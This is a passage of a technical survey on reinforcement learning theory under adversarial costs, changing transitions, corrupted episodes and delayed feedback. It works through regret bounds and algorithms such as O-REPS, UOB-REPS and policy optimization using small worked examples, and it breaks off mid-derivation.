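# Adversarial costs, corrupted episodes, changing dynamics and delayed feedback in reinforcement learning theory

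## The learning problem, and what an adversary may change

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with learning to act by trial and error. A program, called the learner or agent, takes actions in an environment that responds to them. After each action it pays a cost or collects a reward, and it tries to improve with experience. Most of the theory assumes that the environment follows fixed rules and that the learner sees the consequences of an action at once. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) credits Even-Dar and colleagues with the first departure from these assumptions, in 2009, when they let the costs change arbitrarily from one round of play to the next. Researchers have since let an adversary choose the dynamics as well, corrupt a limited number of rounds, or delay the feedback.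 They have also studied environments that drift without an adversary.

The adversary is mostly a device for proofs, because a guarantee that holds against the worst possible costs also holds when the costs come from any other source. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) is motivated by click fraud and attacks on game-playing agents, but also by patients in a clinical trial who ignore their prescriptions.

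### Episodes, policies and values

The common model is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP). The learner plays K episodes of H steps each, and every episode begins in the same start state. At step h the learner observes the current state s, picks one of A actions, a, and incurs a cost c_h(s,a) between 0 and 1. The environment then draws the next state s′ with probability p_h(s′|s,a). These probabilities make up the transition function, and "Markov" means that they depend only on the current step, state and action. The learner knows the states, the actions and the episode length, but usually not the transition function. Some papers maximize rewards instead of minimizing costs, and a change of sign converts one into the other.

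A two-step example illustrates the definitions. In the start state, the learner goes left or right at no cost. Left leads to state x with probability 0.8 and to state y with probability 0.2, and right swaps these probabilities. One of the two states costs 1 and the other costs 0, whatever the learner does there. The episode then ends.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: π_h(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s at step h. In the example only the first choice matters, so a policy comes down to one number z, the probability of going left. The value function V_h^π(s) is the expected cost from step h to the end of the episode for a learner who is in s and follows π. The Q-function Q_h^π(s,a) is the same expected cost when the learner takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Two identities, the Bellman equations, tie them together:

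Q_h^π(s,a) = c_h(s,a) + Σ_s′ p_h(s′|s,a) · V_{h+1}^π(s′)

V_h^π(s) = Σ_a π_h(a|s) · Q_h^π(s,a)

No costs remain after the last step, so V_{H+1} is zero, and one can compute the earlier values by working backwards, which is called dynamic programming. When x is the costly state, going left has a Q-value of 0.8 and going right has a Q-value of 0.2, so the policy z has value 0.8z + 0.2(1−z) = 0.2 + 0.6z.

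There is another way to get that number. The occupancy measure q_h^π(s,a) is the probability that a learner who follows π is in state s at step h and takes action a there. The expected cost of a step is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the chance of being at that pair times the cost of being there. Adding up the steps gives

V_1^π(start) = Σ_{h,s,a} q_h^π(s,a) · c_h(s,a) = ⟨q^π, c⟩,

the dot product of the occupancy measure and the cost function. In the example the policy z reaches x with probability 0.2 + 0.6z, and only x costs anything, so the two calculations agree.

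The change of variables simplifies the problem for longer episodes. The expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure but a complicated function of the policy, because the chance of reaching a late state is a sum of products of action probabilities from all the earlier steps. The conditions that a table of numbers must meet to be an occupancy measure are also linear: no entry is negative, the first step puts all its probability on the start state, and the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there from the step before. Finding the best policy for a known cost function is therefore a linear program, which Neu and Pike-Burke (2020) write out in full in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. The corresponding policy π_h(a|s) is q_h(s,a) divided by its total over all actions in s. When the transition function is unknown, authors often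 use triples q_h(s,a,s′), which include the next state and determine both a policy and a transition function.

### What the learner sees

After an episode, the learner knows which states it visited and which actions it took there, but what it learns about the costs depends on the feedback model. With full-information feedback, it sees the episode's whole cost function, including the costs of states it never reached. With bandit feedback, named after slot machines because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine she plays, it sees only the costs of the state-action pairs it visited. In this case, a learner that ends up in y sees the cost it incurred there but learns nothing about the cost of x. It also has no simulator in which to try the other branch.

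A common remedy is to estimate the missing costs by weighting. Suppose the learner's policy reaches x with probability 0.5, and x costs 1. The learner records 1/0.5 = 2 in an episode that passes through x and 0 in an episode that misses it, so the average record is 1, the true cost. The estimate is noisy for a pair that the policy rarely visits, because it is almost always zero and occasionally very large. The method also requires the probability of reaching x, which depends on the transition function, and the learner may not know that function.

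### Static and dynamic regret

An adversary can make every action expensive, so a learner's total cost is a poor measure of how well it learned. Theorists compare the total with what some benchmark would have paid on the same costs, and they call the difference regret. Write π^k for the learner's policy in episode k and V^{k,π} for the expected cost of a policy π in that episode. Then

static regret = Σ_k V^{k,π^k} − min_π Σ_k V^{k,π}

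dynamic regret = Σ_k ( V^{k,π^k} − min_π V^{k,π} ).

The static benchmark is the single policy that performs best in hindsight over all K episodes, while the dynamic benchmark allows a different policy in each episode.

Suppose the costly state in the example alternates between x and y, starting with x, over an even number of episodes. The policy z has expected cost 0.2 + 0.6z when x is costly and 0.8 − 0.6z when y is, so its average over the episodes is 0.5 for every z. The best policy for each episode goes right when x is costly and left when y is, with expected cost 0.2. A learner that chooses left or right with equal probability has expected cost 0.5 in every episode, so its static regret is zero and its dynamic regret is 0.3K.

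Dynamic regret is always at least as large as static regret, because the dynamic benchmark can change policies between episodes but doesn't have to. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, call it the stronger measure for that reason. In some problems, every learner's dynamic regret grows linearly with the number of episodes, K. Suppose a coin toss before each episode decides which state will cost 1. The learner has to choose before it sees the result, so its average cost is 0.5 per episode whatever it does, while the dynamic benchmark's is 0.2. Every learner then has an expected dynamic regret of 0.3K. Authors therefore limit how much the environment can change when they use dynamic regret, and use static regret when they let costs change without limit.

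In either case, the aim is for regret to grow more slowly than K, so that the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. If regret grows like √K, quadrupling the number of episodes only doubles it.

### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

An adversary could choose the alternating costs before the first episode. An adversary that fixes all its choices in advance is called oblivious. An adaptive adversary may react to what has happened so far, including the learner's earlier random choices, but not to the random choice the learner is about to make. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that the two types are equivalent when the learner's algorithm is deterministic, because the adversary can work out all the learner's moves in advance.

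That is also a reason for the learner to randomize. Suppose the learner in the example picks left or right by a deterministic rule based on past costs. An adversary who knows the rule can make x costly whenever the rule picks left and y costly whenever it picks right. The learner then incurs a cost of 0.8 in every episode, while the fixed policy of tossing a coin would have incurred 0.5, so static regret is at least 0.3K.

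Papers differ in how much the adversary knows. In *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020), an oblivious adversary fixes the delays before play starts. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) lets each cost function depend on the learner's algorithm and on all the randomness of earlier episodes. The adversary of Lykouris and colleagues knows even more, because it sees the randomized policy the learner has committed to for the coming episode before deciding whether to interfere. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) belongs to the ordinary theory with fixed rules, but even there an adversary picks the start state of every episode.

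Regret is less meaningful against an adaptive adversary. The formula evaluates the benchmark policy on the costs that actually occurred, but the adversary chose those costs in response to the learner and might have chosen others if the benchmark policy had been playing. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, consider the standard definition inadequate here and propose "policy regret", which uses the costs the benchmark would have incurred had it played from the start. Most work on MDPs keeps the standard definition.

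### Exponential weights

A learner who faces changing costs needs a rule that shifts probability towards the actions that have had low costs without giving up on the others. The usual rule is exponential weights, which multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−η × its estimated cost), where η is the learning rate, and then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. If the learner starts with equal probabilities and repeats this step, each action has a probability proportional to exp(−η × its total cost so far), which is how *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) states the rule. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) lists other names for it, namely Hedge (after a 1997 paper by Freund and Schapire), the multiplicative weight update and the weighted majority forecaster.

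If η = 0.5 in the alternating example, with full-information feedback, known transitions and even odds at the start, the learner's probabilities repeat every two episodes. In the first episode x is costly, so left has an expected cost of 0.8 and right 0.2, and the update lowers the probability of left from 0.5 to about 0.43. In the second episode y is costly. After that episode both actions have a total expected cost of 1, and the probabilities return to one half each. The learner therefore favours right in the even episodes, when left is better, and its expected cost is 0.5 in the odd episodes and about 0.54 in the even ones.

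A smaller η makes the learner respond less to the last episode. The textbook choice for N options and K rounds is η = √(8 ln N / K), which is about 0.024 for two options and 10,000 episodes. With that setting, the learner's total cost under the alternation is near 5,000, about 11 units more than that of the best fixed policy. But a small η also slows learning when the costs have a lasting pattern. If x were costly in every episode, this learner would need about 155 episodes to bring the probability of left below one in ten.

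In an MDP the "options" can be several things. The most literal approach treats every deterministic policy as one option, as Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback*, do in one of their algorithms. There are A^(HS) such policies when each step has S states. With 3 actions, 10 states and 5 steps that comes to about 7 × 10²³, so the method is useful for proofs and useless on a computer. Policy optimization runs a separate copy of the rule at every state instead, with the estimated Q-value in the place of the cost:

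π_h^{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_h^k(a|s) · exp(−η · Q_h^k(s,a)),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Other algorithms apply a related update to the occupancy measure as a whole, which takes advantage of the fact that cost is linear in it.

### Optimism

The second tool deals with an unknown transition function. The learner counts how often it has taken action a in state s at step h and where it went next. The observed frequencies estimate p_h(·|s,a), and the learner puts an interval around each one whose width shrinks roughly like 1/√n after n visits. The transition functions that fit inside these intervals form a confidence set, which contains the true one with high probability. The learner then finds the policy and the transition function in the set that together give the lowest expected cost, and plays that policy. This is called optimism in the face of uncertainty, because the learner acts on the most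 favourable model that the data allow.

Suppose x is costly, and the learner has gone left many times and right only four times, landing in x twice. Its data on right might be compatible with any probability of reaching x from 0.1 to 0.9. The optimistic learner acts as if the probability were 0.1 and goes right. If right is the better action, the learner has found it. If not, each further attempt adds data that narrows the interval, until right looks worse than left even at the lowest plausible probability and the learner stops choosing it.

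Searching jointly over policies and models can be awkward to compute, so many algorithms instead run ordinary dynamic programming on the observed frequencies and subtract an amount from the cost of each state-action pair (or add a bonus to its reward) that is larger for pairs with few visits. Neu and Pike-Burke prove that every model-searching algorithm has an equivalent that uses bonuses.

Optimism uses past visits as evidence about the current transition function, which works only if that function stays fixed. Exponential weights can handle changing costs, so algorithms for changing costs and fixed but unknown dynamics usually combine the two. These algorithms run into trouble when an adversary changes the transitions, because the visit counts then mix observations from different transition functions.

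### Counting states and time

Authors use the same letters for different quantities, and a bound copied from one paper into another can be wrong by a power of H. Below, S is the number of states available at each step, the transition function may differ from step to step, and K counts episodes. Jin, Jin and colleagues divide the states into layers, one for each step, and count all layers together. Their number of states |X| is therefore HS in the present notation, their horizon L is H, and their T is the number of episodes K. In most other papers T is the number of steps, HK. An expression such as L|X|√(|A|T) in their notation becomes

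H · HS · √(AK) = H²S√(AK).

Reading |X| as the number of states at one step and T as the number of steps would give H^(3/2)·S√(AK), which is too small by a factor of √H. The differences in what |X| and T mean sometimes cancel. For example, L√(|X||A|T) in the layered notation and √(H²SAT) in the notation of Jin, Bubeck and colleagues both equal H^(3/2)·√(SAK).

Some authors assume that all steps share one transition function. According to Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, two well-known algorithms have an extra factor of √H in their regret without that assumption. Mao and colleagues write M for the number of episodes, K for the number of episodes between two restarts of their algorithm, and D for the number of these intervals, but below, D always means a total delay. Õ(·) omits constants and logarithmic factors.

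### The interventions

Lykouris and colleagues group earlier work on adversarial rewards and transitions under the phrase "adversarial intervention". In this report, an intervention is any departure from fixed, immediately observed rewards and transitions, so the term also covers drift and delay, which may involve no adversary in the ordinary sense.

With adversarial costs, each episode has its own cost function c^k and the transition function stays fixed. With adversarial transitions, the dynamics change too, either at every step or, in the model of Schlisselberg and colleagues, at a fixed set of Λ steps in each episode. Their motivating example is a network with one vulnerable router. An ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and step (a Markov policy), but under adversarial transitions a policy that uses the whole episode so far can do better. Researchers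 therefore measure static regret using either kind of policy as the benchmark.

In the corrupted setting, one underlying MDP governs most episodes, and an adversary replaces it in the rest. The corruption level C is the number of corrupted episodes or, in some papers, the total size of the changes. Lykouris and colleagues assume that the learner does not know C. They compare the learner with the best policy for each episode's actual MDP, which is formally dynamic regret. However, the same policy is best in every uncorrupted episode, and the learner can lose at most H in each of the C corrupted ones. Other authors compare the learner with a single policy throughout.

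A drifting environment has no normal state, and the variation budget Δ limits its total change. Mao and colleagues define Δ as a sum over every step and every pair of consecutive episodes. Each term adds the largest change in any state-action pair's expected reward to the largest change in any state-action pair's transition probabilities. The alternating example changes rapidly, by 1 from each episode to the next, so it uses a budget of K − 1.

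Delay affects only the learner's information, not the environment. The feedback from episode k arrives at the end of episode k + d^k, and the total delay D is the sum of the d^k. If the feedback from each of the K episodes arrives three episodes late, D is 3K. In some models only the costs are delayed, while in others the record of visited states is delayed too. The costs are usually also adversarial.

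| Intervention | What it alters | What limits it | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial costs | The cost function of every episode | Nothing, beyond costs between 0 and 1 | Static |
| Adversarial transitions | The transition function, usually with the costs | Nothing, or the number Λ of affected steps | Static, against Markov or history-dependent policies |
| Corrupted episodes | Rewards and transitions in some episodes | Corruption level C | Against the best policy of each episode, or one fixed policy |
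| Drift | Rewards and transitions, from episode to episode | Variation budget Δ | Dynamic |
| Delay | When the feedback arrives | Total delay D | Static |

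## Adversarial costs: optimizing over occupancy measures

When only the costs are adversarial, a learner can keep its static regret near √K even if the transition function is initially unknown and it observes only the costs it incurs. Researchers took about ten years to prove this. They first assumed a known transition function and fully observed costs, then removed these assumptions one at a time.

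### Dropping the assumptions

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) studied a continuing task, which never resets to a start state. The learner knew the transition function and saw the whole cost function after every step. Zimin and Neu, in *Online Learning in Episodic Markovian Decision Processes by Relative Entropy Policy Search*, describe the algorithm as splitting the global problem into a small decision problem at each state. Its regret after T steps was of order τ²√(T ln A), where τ is a bound on the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before a policy's starting state stops mattering. Episodic tasks need no assumption about mixing, because every episode begins in the same state.

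In 2010 Neu, György and Szepesvári moved to the episodic setting and gave the learner only bandit feedback. Their regret bound was of order H²√(AK)/α, where every policy must reach every state with probability at least α. In the two-step example of the previous section α is 0.2, since even a learner who always goes right ends up in x one time in five. In longer problems α can be much smaller. If a state lies behind ten turns in a row, and a policy that tries to avoid it makes each turn with probability 0.2, then α is at most 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. In a deterministic environment α is usually zero, which makes the bound infinite, because a policy that always goes left never reaches the states on the right.

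Continuing tasks with bandit feedback were also difficult. In *Online Markov Decision Processes under Bandit Feedback*, Neu, György and colleagues report regret of order T^(2/3) ln T as the state of the art for a learner who knows the transitions, where T is again the number of steps.

Neu, György and Szepesvári (2012) studied unknown dynamics with full-information feedback. Their algorithm randomly perturbed past costs and followed the policy that looked best in an optimistic model, with regret H²SA√K. Zimin and Neu (2013) removed α from the bandit bound for known dynamics with O-REPS, which became the basis for the later algorithms. Rosenberg and Mansour (2019) extended O-REPS to unknown dynamics with full information in *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes*. A second paper of theirs that year covered bandit feedback, with regret growing like K^(3/4). Jin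 and colleagues reduced this to √K with UOB-REPS.

The table gives the rates for the episodic problem without logarithmic factors, converted to S states at each step.

| Work | Transitions | Costs the learner sees | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neu, György and Szepesvári, 2010 | Known, every state reached with probability α | Visited pairs | H²√(AK)/α |
| Neu, György and Szepesvári, 2012 | Unknown | All | H²SA√K |
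| Zimin and Neu | Known | All | H√K |
| Zimin and Neu | Known | Visited pairs | H√(SAK) |
| Rosenberg and Mansour | Unknown | All | H²S√(AK) |
| Rosenberg and Mansour, second paper | Unknown | Visited pairs | H^(5/2)·S·A^(1/4)·K^(3/4) |
| Jin and colleagues | Unknown | Visited pairs | H²S√(AK) |

### O-REPS, with known dynamics

The name stands for online relative entropy policy search. The algorithm chooses an occupancy measure and then derives the policy from it. The linear conditions on an occupancy measure define a polytope, a flat-sided body in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair at each step. Before each episode, the learner picks a point q in this polytope without having seen the cost function c, and it then incurs cost ⟨q, c⟩. This is online linear optimization, for which good algorithms already existed.

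O-REPS starts with the policy that gives every action the same probability. Each episode then goes as follows.

1. The learner plays the policy π^k that belongs to its current occupancy measure q^k.
2. It estimates the cost of each visited pair as ĉ^k(s,a) = c^k(s,a)/q^k(s,a) and sets the estimate to zero for all other pairs. With full information it uses the true costs.
3. It moves to the occupancy measure q^{k+1} that minimizes η⟨q, ĉ^k⟩ + D(q‖q^k) over the polytope.
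4. It recovers the next policy π^{k+1} by dividing each entry of q^{k+1} by its state's total.

The third step is mirror descent. D is the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q‖q′) = Σ q ln(q/q′) − Σ (q − q′),

with both sums over all steps, states and actions. It is zero when the two tables agree and grows as they move apart. The first term of the objective pulls the learner towards pairs that were cheap in the last episode, and D keeps it from moving far on the evidence of a single episode.

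The learner can solve this problem in two stages. It first solves the problem without the polytope constraint by multiplying every entry of q^k by exp(−η·ĉ^k), which is the exponential weights rule applied to state-action pairs. The result is generally not an occupancy measure, so the learner then projects it onto the polytope by finding the point there with the smallest relative entropy to this result.

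In the two-step example, suppose the learner goes left with probability z = 0.5, x costs 1, η is 0.5 and the learner sees all costs. It reaches x and y with probability 0.5 each. The multiplication lowers the entry for x to 0.30 and leaves y at 0.5. These numbers don't add up to 1, and they contradict the first step, where the learner still goes left half the time. A table is consistent only if x has probability 0.2 + 0.6z. The projection picks the consistent table with z ≈ 0.445, so the learner reaches x with probability 0.467. Exponential weights at the start state alone, with the same η, lowered z to 0.43. O-REPS takes a smaller step because the relative entropy penalizes changes in both the learner's first choice and how often it visits x and y.

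For a larger problem, Zimin and Neu use Lagrange multipliers, auxiliary variables that enforce the constraints, to show that the new occupancy measure has the form

q_h^{k+1}(s,a) = q_h^k(s,a) · exp( v(s) − η·ĉ_h^k(s,a) − Σ_s′ p_h(s′|s,a)·v(s′) ) / Z_h.

Here Z_h makes the entries of step h add up to 1, and v contains one number for each state. The formula resembles an update with Q-values, because v carries the costs of later states back to the actions that lead there. But the learner has to find all the numbers in v together, instead of working backwards through the episode. It does this by minimizing the sum of ln Z_h over the steps, which is an unconstrained convex problem.

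### Why rare states do no harm

The standard analysis of mirror descent bounds the regret by two terms:

D(q*‖q¹)/η + η · Σ_k Σ_{h,s,a} q_h^k(s,a) · ĉ_h^k(s,a)²,

where q* is the occupancy measure of the best fixed policy. The first term measures how far the learner has to travel from its starting point, and D(q*‖q¹) is at most H ln(SA). The second is the price of reacting to noisy estimates.

Rare pairs have very noisy estimates, which is why the earlier bound needed α. Here the occupancy measure in front of the square compensates. Take a pair that costs 1 and that the learner visits with probability 0.01. Its estimate is 100 in one episode out of a hundred, and in that episode it contributes 0.01 × 100² = 100 to the sum, an average of 1 per episode. A pair that the learner visits half the time contributes 0.5 × 2² = 2 in every other episode, which is also 1 on average. There are HSA pairs,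 so the second term is at most η·HSAK. With η = √(ln(SA)/(SAK)) the two terms are equal, and the regret is at most

2H√(SAK ln(SA)).

With full information, the costs never exceed 1 and the entries of q^k add up to H, so the second term shrinks to ηHK. The regret bound then becomes 2H√(K ln(SA)). Observing only the costs of visited state-action pairs therefore multiplies the bound by about √(SA).

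Zimin and Neu also show that the bandit bound is nearly the best possible. Their hard instance has S separate chains, each a row of H bandit problems with A actions, and the learner enters a chain at random. Each of the HS states then receives about K/S visits, and no learner can avoid regret of order √(A·K/S) in a bandit problem with that many rounds. Summing over the HS states gives H√(SAK). The lower bound has a constant of 0.04, and its rate differs from that of the upper bound only by a logarithmic factor.

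### Planning with uncertain transitions

A learner that doesn't know the transition function p can't write down the polytope, because the conditions that connect one step to the next contain p. It also can't compute the probability of visiting a pair, which O-REPS needs to estimate costs. With full-information feedback, only the first problem arises, and Rosenberg and Mansour solve it with UC-O-REPS ("UC" for upper confidence).

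UC-O-REPS builds its confidence set around the observed frequencies p̄. After N visits to a pair, the set admits every distribution over next states whose total absolute difference from p̄ is at most

√(2S·ln(HSAK/δ)/N),

where δ is the probability of error that the learner tolerates. The learner updates the set only when the number of visits to some pair has doubled. One pair can double its count only about log₂ K times, so the number of updates is at most about HSA·log₂ K, far below K in a long run.

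The learner now optimizes over all tables q(s,a,s′) that satisfy the flow conditions and whose implied transition function lies in the confidence set. Multiplying by the denominators makes these constraints linear, so the feasible set is again a polytope. With high probability, it contains the polytope for the true transition function, so the best fixed policy remains available and the mirror-descent analysis still bounds the learner's regret against it.

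However, the learner may now choose a table that no policy can produce in the real environment. It might plan to reach x with probability 0.1 when its policy leads there with probability 0.3. The planned occupancy measure q̂^k can therefore differ from the actual one, q^k, which results from playing the same policy under the true transitions. The learner's expected cost is ⟨q^k, c^k⟩, but mirror descent controls only ⟨q̂^k, c^k⟩. Rosenberg and Mansour bound the difference using the shrinking confidence set, as in earlier work on fixed costs. Their algorithm's expected regret is at most 25H²S√(AK ln K).

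UC-O-REPS can also minimize convex functions of the occupancy measure. For instance, if each episode has several cost functions, the learner can minimize the largest of the expected total costs. It can also minimize an objective that penalizes risk.

### Estimating costs with an upper occupancy bound

Under bandit feedback, the learner sees a state-action pair's cost only when it visits the pair, so its estimate must account for the probability of a visit. Suppose a pair costs 0.6 and the learner visits it with probability 0.1. Dividing by the true probability gives an estimate of 0.6/0.1 = 6 on a visit and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. The learner doesn't know the true probability, so Rosenberg and Mansour's second 2019 paper uses the planned probability instead, which can be too high or too low. If the planned probability is 0.05, the estimate is 12 on a visit and averages 1.2, twice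 the true cost. The learner then tends to avoid the pair, so it collects little of the data that would correct the plan.

UOB-REPS divides by the largest probability of a visit that the confidence set allows:

u^k(s,a) = the maximum, over all transition functions in the confidence set, of the probability that π^k visits (s,a).

Jin and colleagues call this the upper occupancy bound. If u is 0.15 in the example, the estimate is 0.6/0.15 = 4 on a visit and averages 0.4. As long as the true transition function lies in the confidence set, u is at least as large as the true probability, so the average estimate never exceeds the true cost. For pairs with little data, the learner underestimates the cost on average, which encourages it to visit them. More visits narrow the confidence set, u approaches the true probability, and the underestimation disappears. This method applies optimism to the cost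 estimates, whereas earlier algorithms applied it to the model.

The full estimator also adds a small constant γ to the denominator:

ĉ^k(s,a) = c^k(s,a) / (u^k(s,a) + γ) on a visit, and 0 otherwise.

With γ = 0.01, the estimate in the example is 0.6/0.16 = 3.75 on a visit and 0.375 on average. γ adds bias but keeps every estimate at or below 1/γ, which is needed for a regret bound that holds with high probability as well as on average.

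The learner computes u by working backwards from the target state. Let f(s̃) be the largest probability of reaching the target from an earlier state s̃. The learner sets f to 1 at the target and to 0 at the other states of the same step. One step earlier, it shifts as much probability as the confidence set permits from next states with low f to next states with high f. Suppose three next states have f-values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 and observed frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each of which may be off by 0.1. Moving 0.1 from the first state to the third raises the average of f from 0.35 to 0.43. The learner then averages over its own action probabilities and repeats the calculation until it reaches the start state. It needs u only for the H pairs it has just visited.

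UOB-REPS also requires a tighter confidence set. UC-O-REPS limits the total deviation over all next states, while UOB-REPS gives each next state its own interval, with a width of roughly √(p̄(s′|s,a)/N) plus a term of order 1/N. This matters because the upper occupancy bound uses a separate worst case for every target state. With 100 equally likely next states and 10,000 visits, ignoring constants and logarithms, the UC-O-REPS set allows a total deviation of √(100/10,000) = 0.1, so any single state could have 0.05 more probability than observed. Over 100 separate worst cases, these excesses add up to 5, compared with 0.1 when each state has its own interval of width √(0.01/10,000) = 0.001. Jin and colleagues find that using the UC-O-REPS set in their proof would make the bound larger by another factor of HS.

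### Adding up the regret

Their proof splits the regret into four sums over the episodes, with q̂, q, u and ĉ as above. They set both the learning rate η and the constant γ to about 1/√(SAK).

| Sum over episodes | What it measures | Size without logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨q^k − q̂^k, c^k⟩ | Transition error: actual visits differ from planned ones | H²S√(AK) |
| ⟨q̂^k, c^k − ĉ^k⟩ | Bias: estimates are too low for the learner's own plan | H²S√(AK) + H√(SAK) |
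| ⟨q̂^k − q*, ĉ^k⟩ | Mirror-descent regret on the estimated costs | H√(SAK) |
| ⟨q*, ĉ^k − c^k⟩ | Bias: estimates are too high for the best fixed policy | H√(SAK) |

The terms cancel in pairs, leaving the regret, ⟨q^k − q*, c^k⟩. The last sum is small because the estimates are too low on average, so it can be positive only by chance, and γ limits how large it can then be.

Optimism increases the second sum, because the learner incurs the true costs but plans with lower ones. The increase at each pair is at most the gap between u and the true probability of a visit, plus γ. In the running example, the average estimate without γ is too low by 0.2 and the planned probability of a visit is at most 0.15, so the increase is at most 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 per episode, which is less than the gap of 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05. These gaps shrink at the same rate as the transition error as the learner collects data.

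Mirror descent with bandit feedback therefore contributes H√(SAK) to the regret, as it does when the dynamics are known. The larger terms in the bound come from learning the transitions, so UOB-REPS has the same regret bound as UC-O-REPS, which is given all the costs.

### The gap that remains

For unknown dynamics, the best lower bound is H^(3/2)·√(SAK), from the work on Q-learning by Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018). It holds even if the learner sees every cost, because the difficulty comes from the unknown transitions. Rosenberg and Mansour cite an older lower bound, equivalent to H√(SAK), which is smaller by a factor of √H. The upper bound exceeds the newer lower bound by a factor of √(HS). Papers that use S for the number of states over all steps write this factor as √S.

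Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound for 10 steps, 10 states per step, 5 actions and a million episodes is about 2.2 million, and the lower bound is about 220,000. With known dynamics, the rate is about 71,000. The largest possible regret is HK, or 10 million.

One part of the gap, the √S in the present notation, comes from estimating whole distributions over next states. After N visits to a state-action pair, the estimated probability of a next state s′ is off by about √(p(s′)/N). Added up over S next states, these errors can reach √(S/N), which is 0.1 for 100 equally likely states and 10,000 visits. Summing over the visits to all state-action pairs at one step gives S√(AK). An error at one step can affect every later step, and there are about H²/2 pairs of an earlier and a later step, so the total is of order H²S√(AK).

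When the costs are fixed, theorists can avoid the √S factor because the learner needs only the average of the optimal value function over the next states. Errors at individual states partly cancel in this average, so its error is about 1/√N = 0.01 times the function's range. Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour (2026) explain in *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* why this argument fails for adversarial costs. It requires each episode's policy to be closely connected to the optimal one, but the analysis of online learning compares the two only in total over all episodes. The value functions change with the costs and the learner's policy, and the proof of Jin and colleagues protects against all of them at once.

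The other part of the gap, √H, arises because the analysis bounds the effect of an error in the estimated transitions by assuming the largest possible cost at every later step. Proofs for fixed costs get a tighter bound by using the variance of an episode's total cost. In 2017, Azar and colleagues had already used both refinements to match the lower bound for fixed costs.

The √S factor is probably a weakness of the method. With full-information feedback, the policy-optimization algorithm of Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour (2026) has a leading term of H²√(SAK), which leaves a gap of only √H. Under bandit feedback, the best known rate is still H²S√(AK), according to Li and Tsuchiya's *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026).

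### The cost of the projection

Jin and colleagues describe UOB-REPS as efficient, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. It still takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to solve an optimization problem over the whole polytope after every episode. With known dynamics, this optimization problem has HS variables, one for each state. With unknown dynamics, it has about 2HS²A more, two for every combination of state, action and next state, to keep the implied transition function inside the confidence set. These additional variables must all be nonnegative.

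For 10 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, this comes to roughly 10,000 variables, which a computer handles easily. For 100 steps, 1,000 states and 10 actions, it is two billion. Dynamic programming also goes through every combination of state, action and next state, but only once, while an iterative solver makes many passes before it converges. Li and Tsuchiya call optimization over occupancy measures computationally demanding for large MDPs. Policy optimization avoids the projection by updating the policy separately in each state.

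## Adversarial costs: updating the policy state by state

Policy optimization runs exponential weights separately at every state, and it is hard to prove that these local updates together produce a good policy. In 2020 the best bound for policy optimization under bandit feedback grew like K^(2/3). A 2021 paper improved the rate to √K, but with an extra factor of H that remained until October 2026.

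### One small problem at each state

The analysis starts from an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002, the performance difference lemma. Let π* be the best fixed policy in hindsight, which the literature calls the comparator, and let q*_h(s) be the probability that it is in state s at step h. In every episode,

V^{k,π^k} − V^{k,π*} = Σ_{h,s} q*_h(s) · Σ_a ( π_h^k(a|s) − π*_h(a|s) ) · Q_h^k(s,a),

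where Q^k is the Q-function of the learner's own policy under the costs of episode k.

To derive it, compare the two policies from a single state s onwards. Their values differ because they choose different actions at s, and because they behave differently afterwards:

V^{π^k}(s) − V^{π*}(s) = Σ_a ( π^k(a|s) − π*(a|s) ) · Q^k(s,a) + Σ_a π*(a|s) Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) · ( V^{π^k}(s′) − V^{π*}(s′) ).

The last term is the same difference one step later, averaged over the states that the comparator reaches. Repeating the expansion until the episode ends gives the lemma, in which each state is weighted by how often the comparator visits it.

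A variant of the two-step example shows the effect of these weights. Going left still leads to x with probability 0.8, and going right with probability 0.2. Now y always costs 0.5, while x offers a good action that costs 0 and a bad one that costs 1. The comparator goes left and picks the good action, so its expected cost is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The learner always goes right and chooses at random in x, so its expected cost is 0.5. At the start state the learner's Q-values are 0.5 for both directions, so the lemma assigns no regret to that choice. All the regret comes from x, where the learner's expected cost is 0.5 higher than the comparator's. The comparator reaches x with probability 0.8, so the regret is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which equals the difference between the two expected costs. But the learner reaches x in only one episode out of five on average, so it rarely tries the actions that determine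 its regret.

The lemma splits the regret into one small problem for each of the HS states. In each, the learner chooses among A options whose costs are the Q-values. If it uses estimates Q̂, exponential weights keeps its regret at state s below about

ln A/η + η · Σ_k Σ_a π^k(a|s) · Q̂^k(s,a)².

The first term does no harm. Weighted by q*, it adds up to H ln A/η, because the comparator is in exactly one state at each step. The second term, the price of noisy estimates, causes the trouble. Suppose the learner knows the transitions and estimates a Q-value by dividing the cost of the rest of the episode, at most H, by the probability of visiting the pair. The inner sum then averages up to H²A/q^k(s), where q^k(s) is the learner's probability of being in s. After weighting, state s contributes up to

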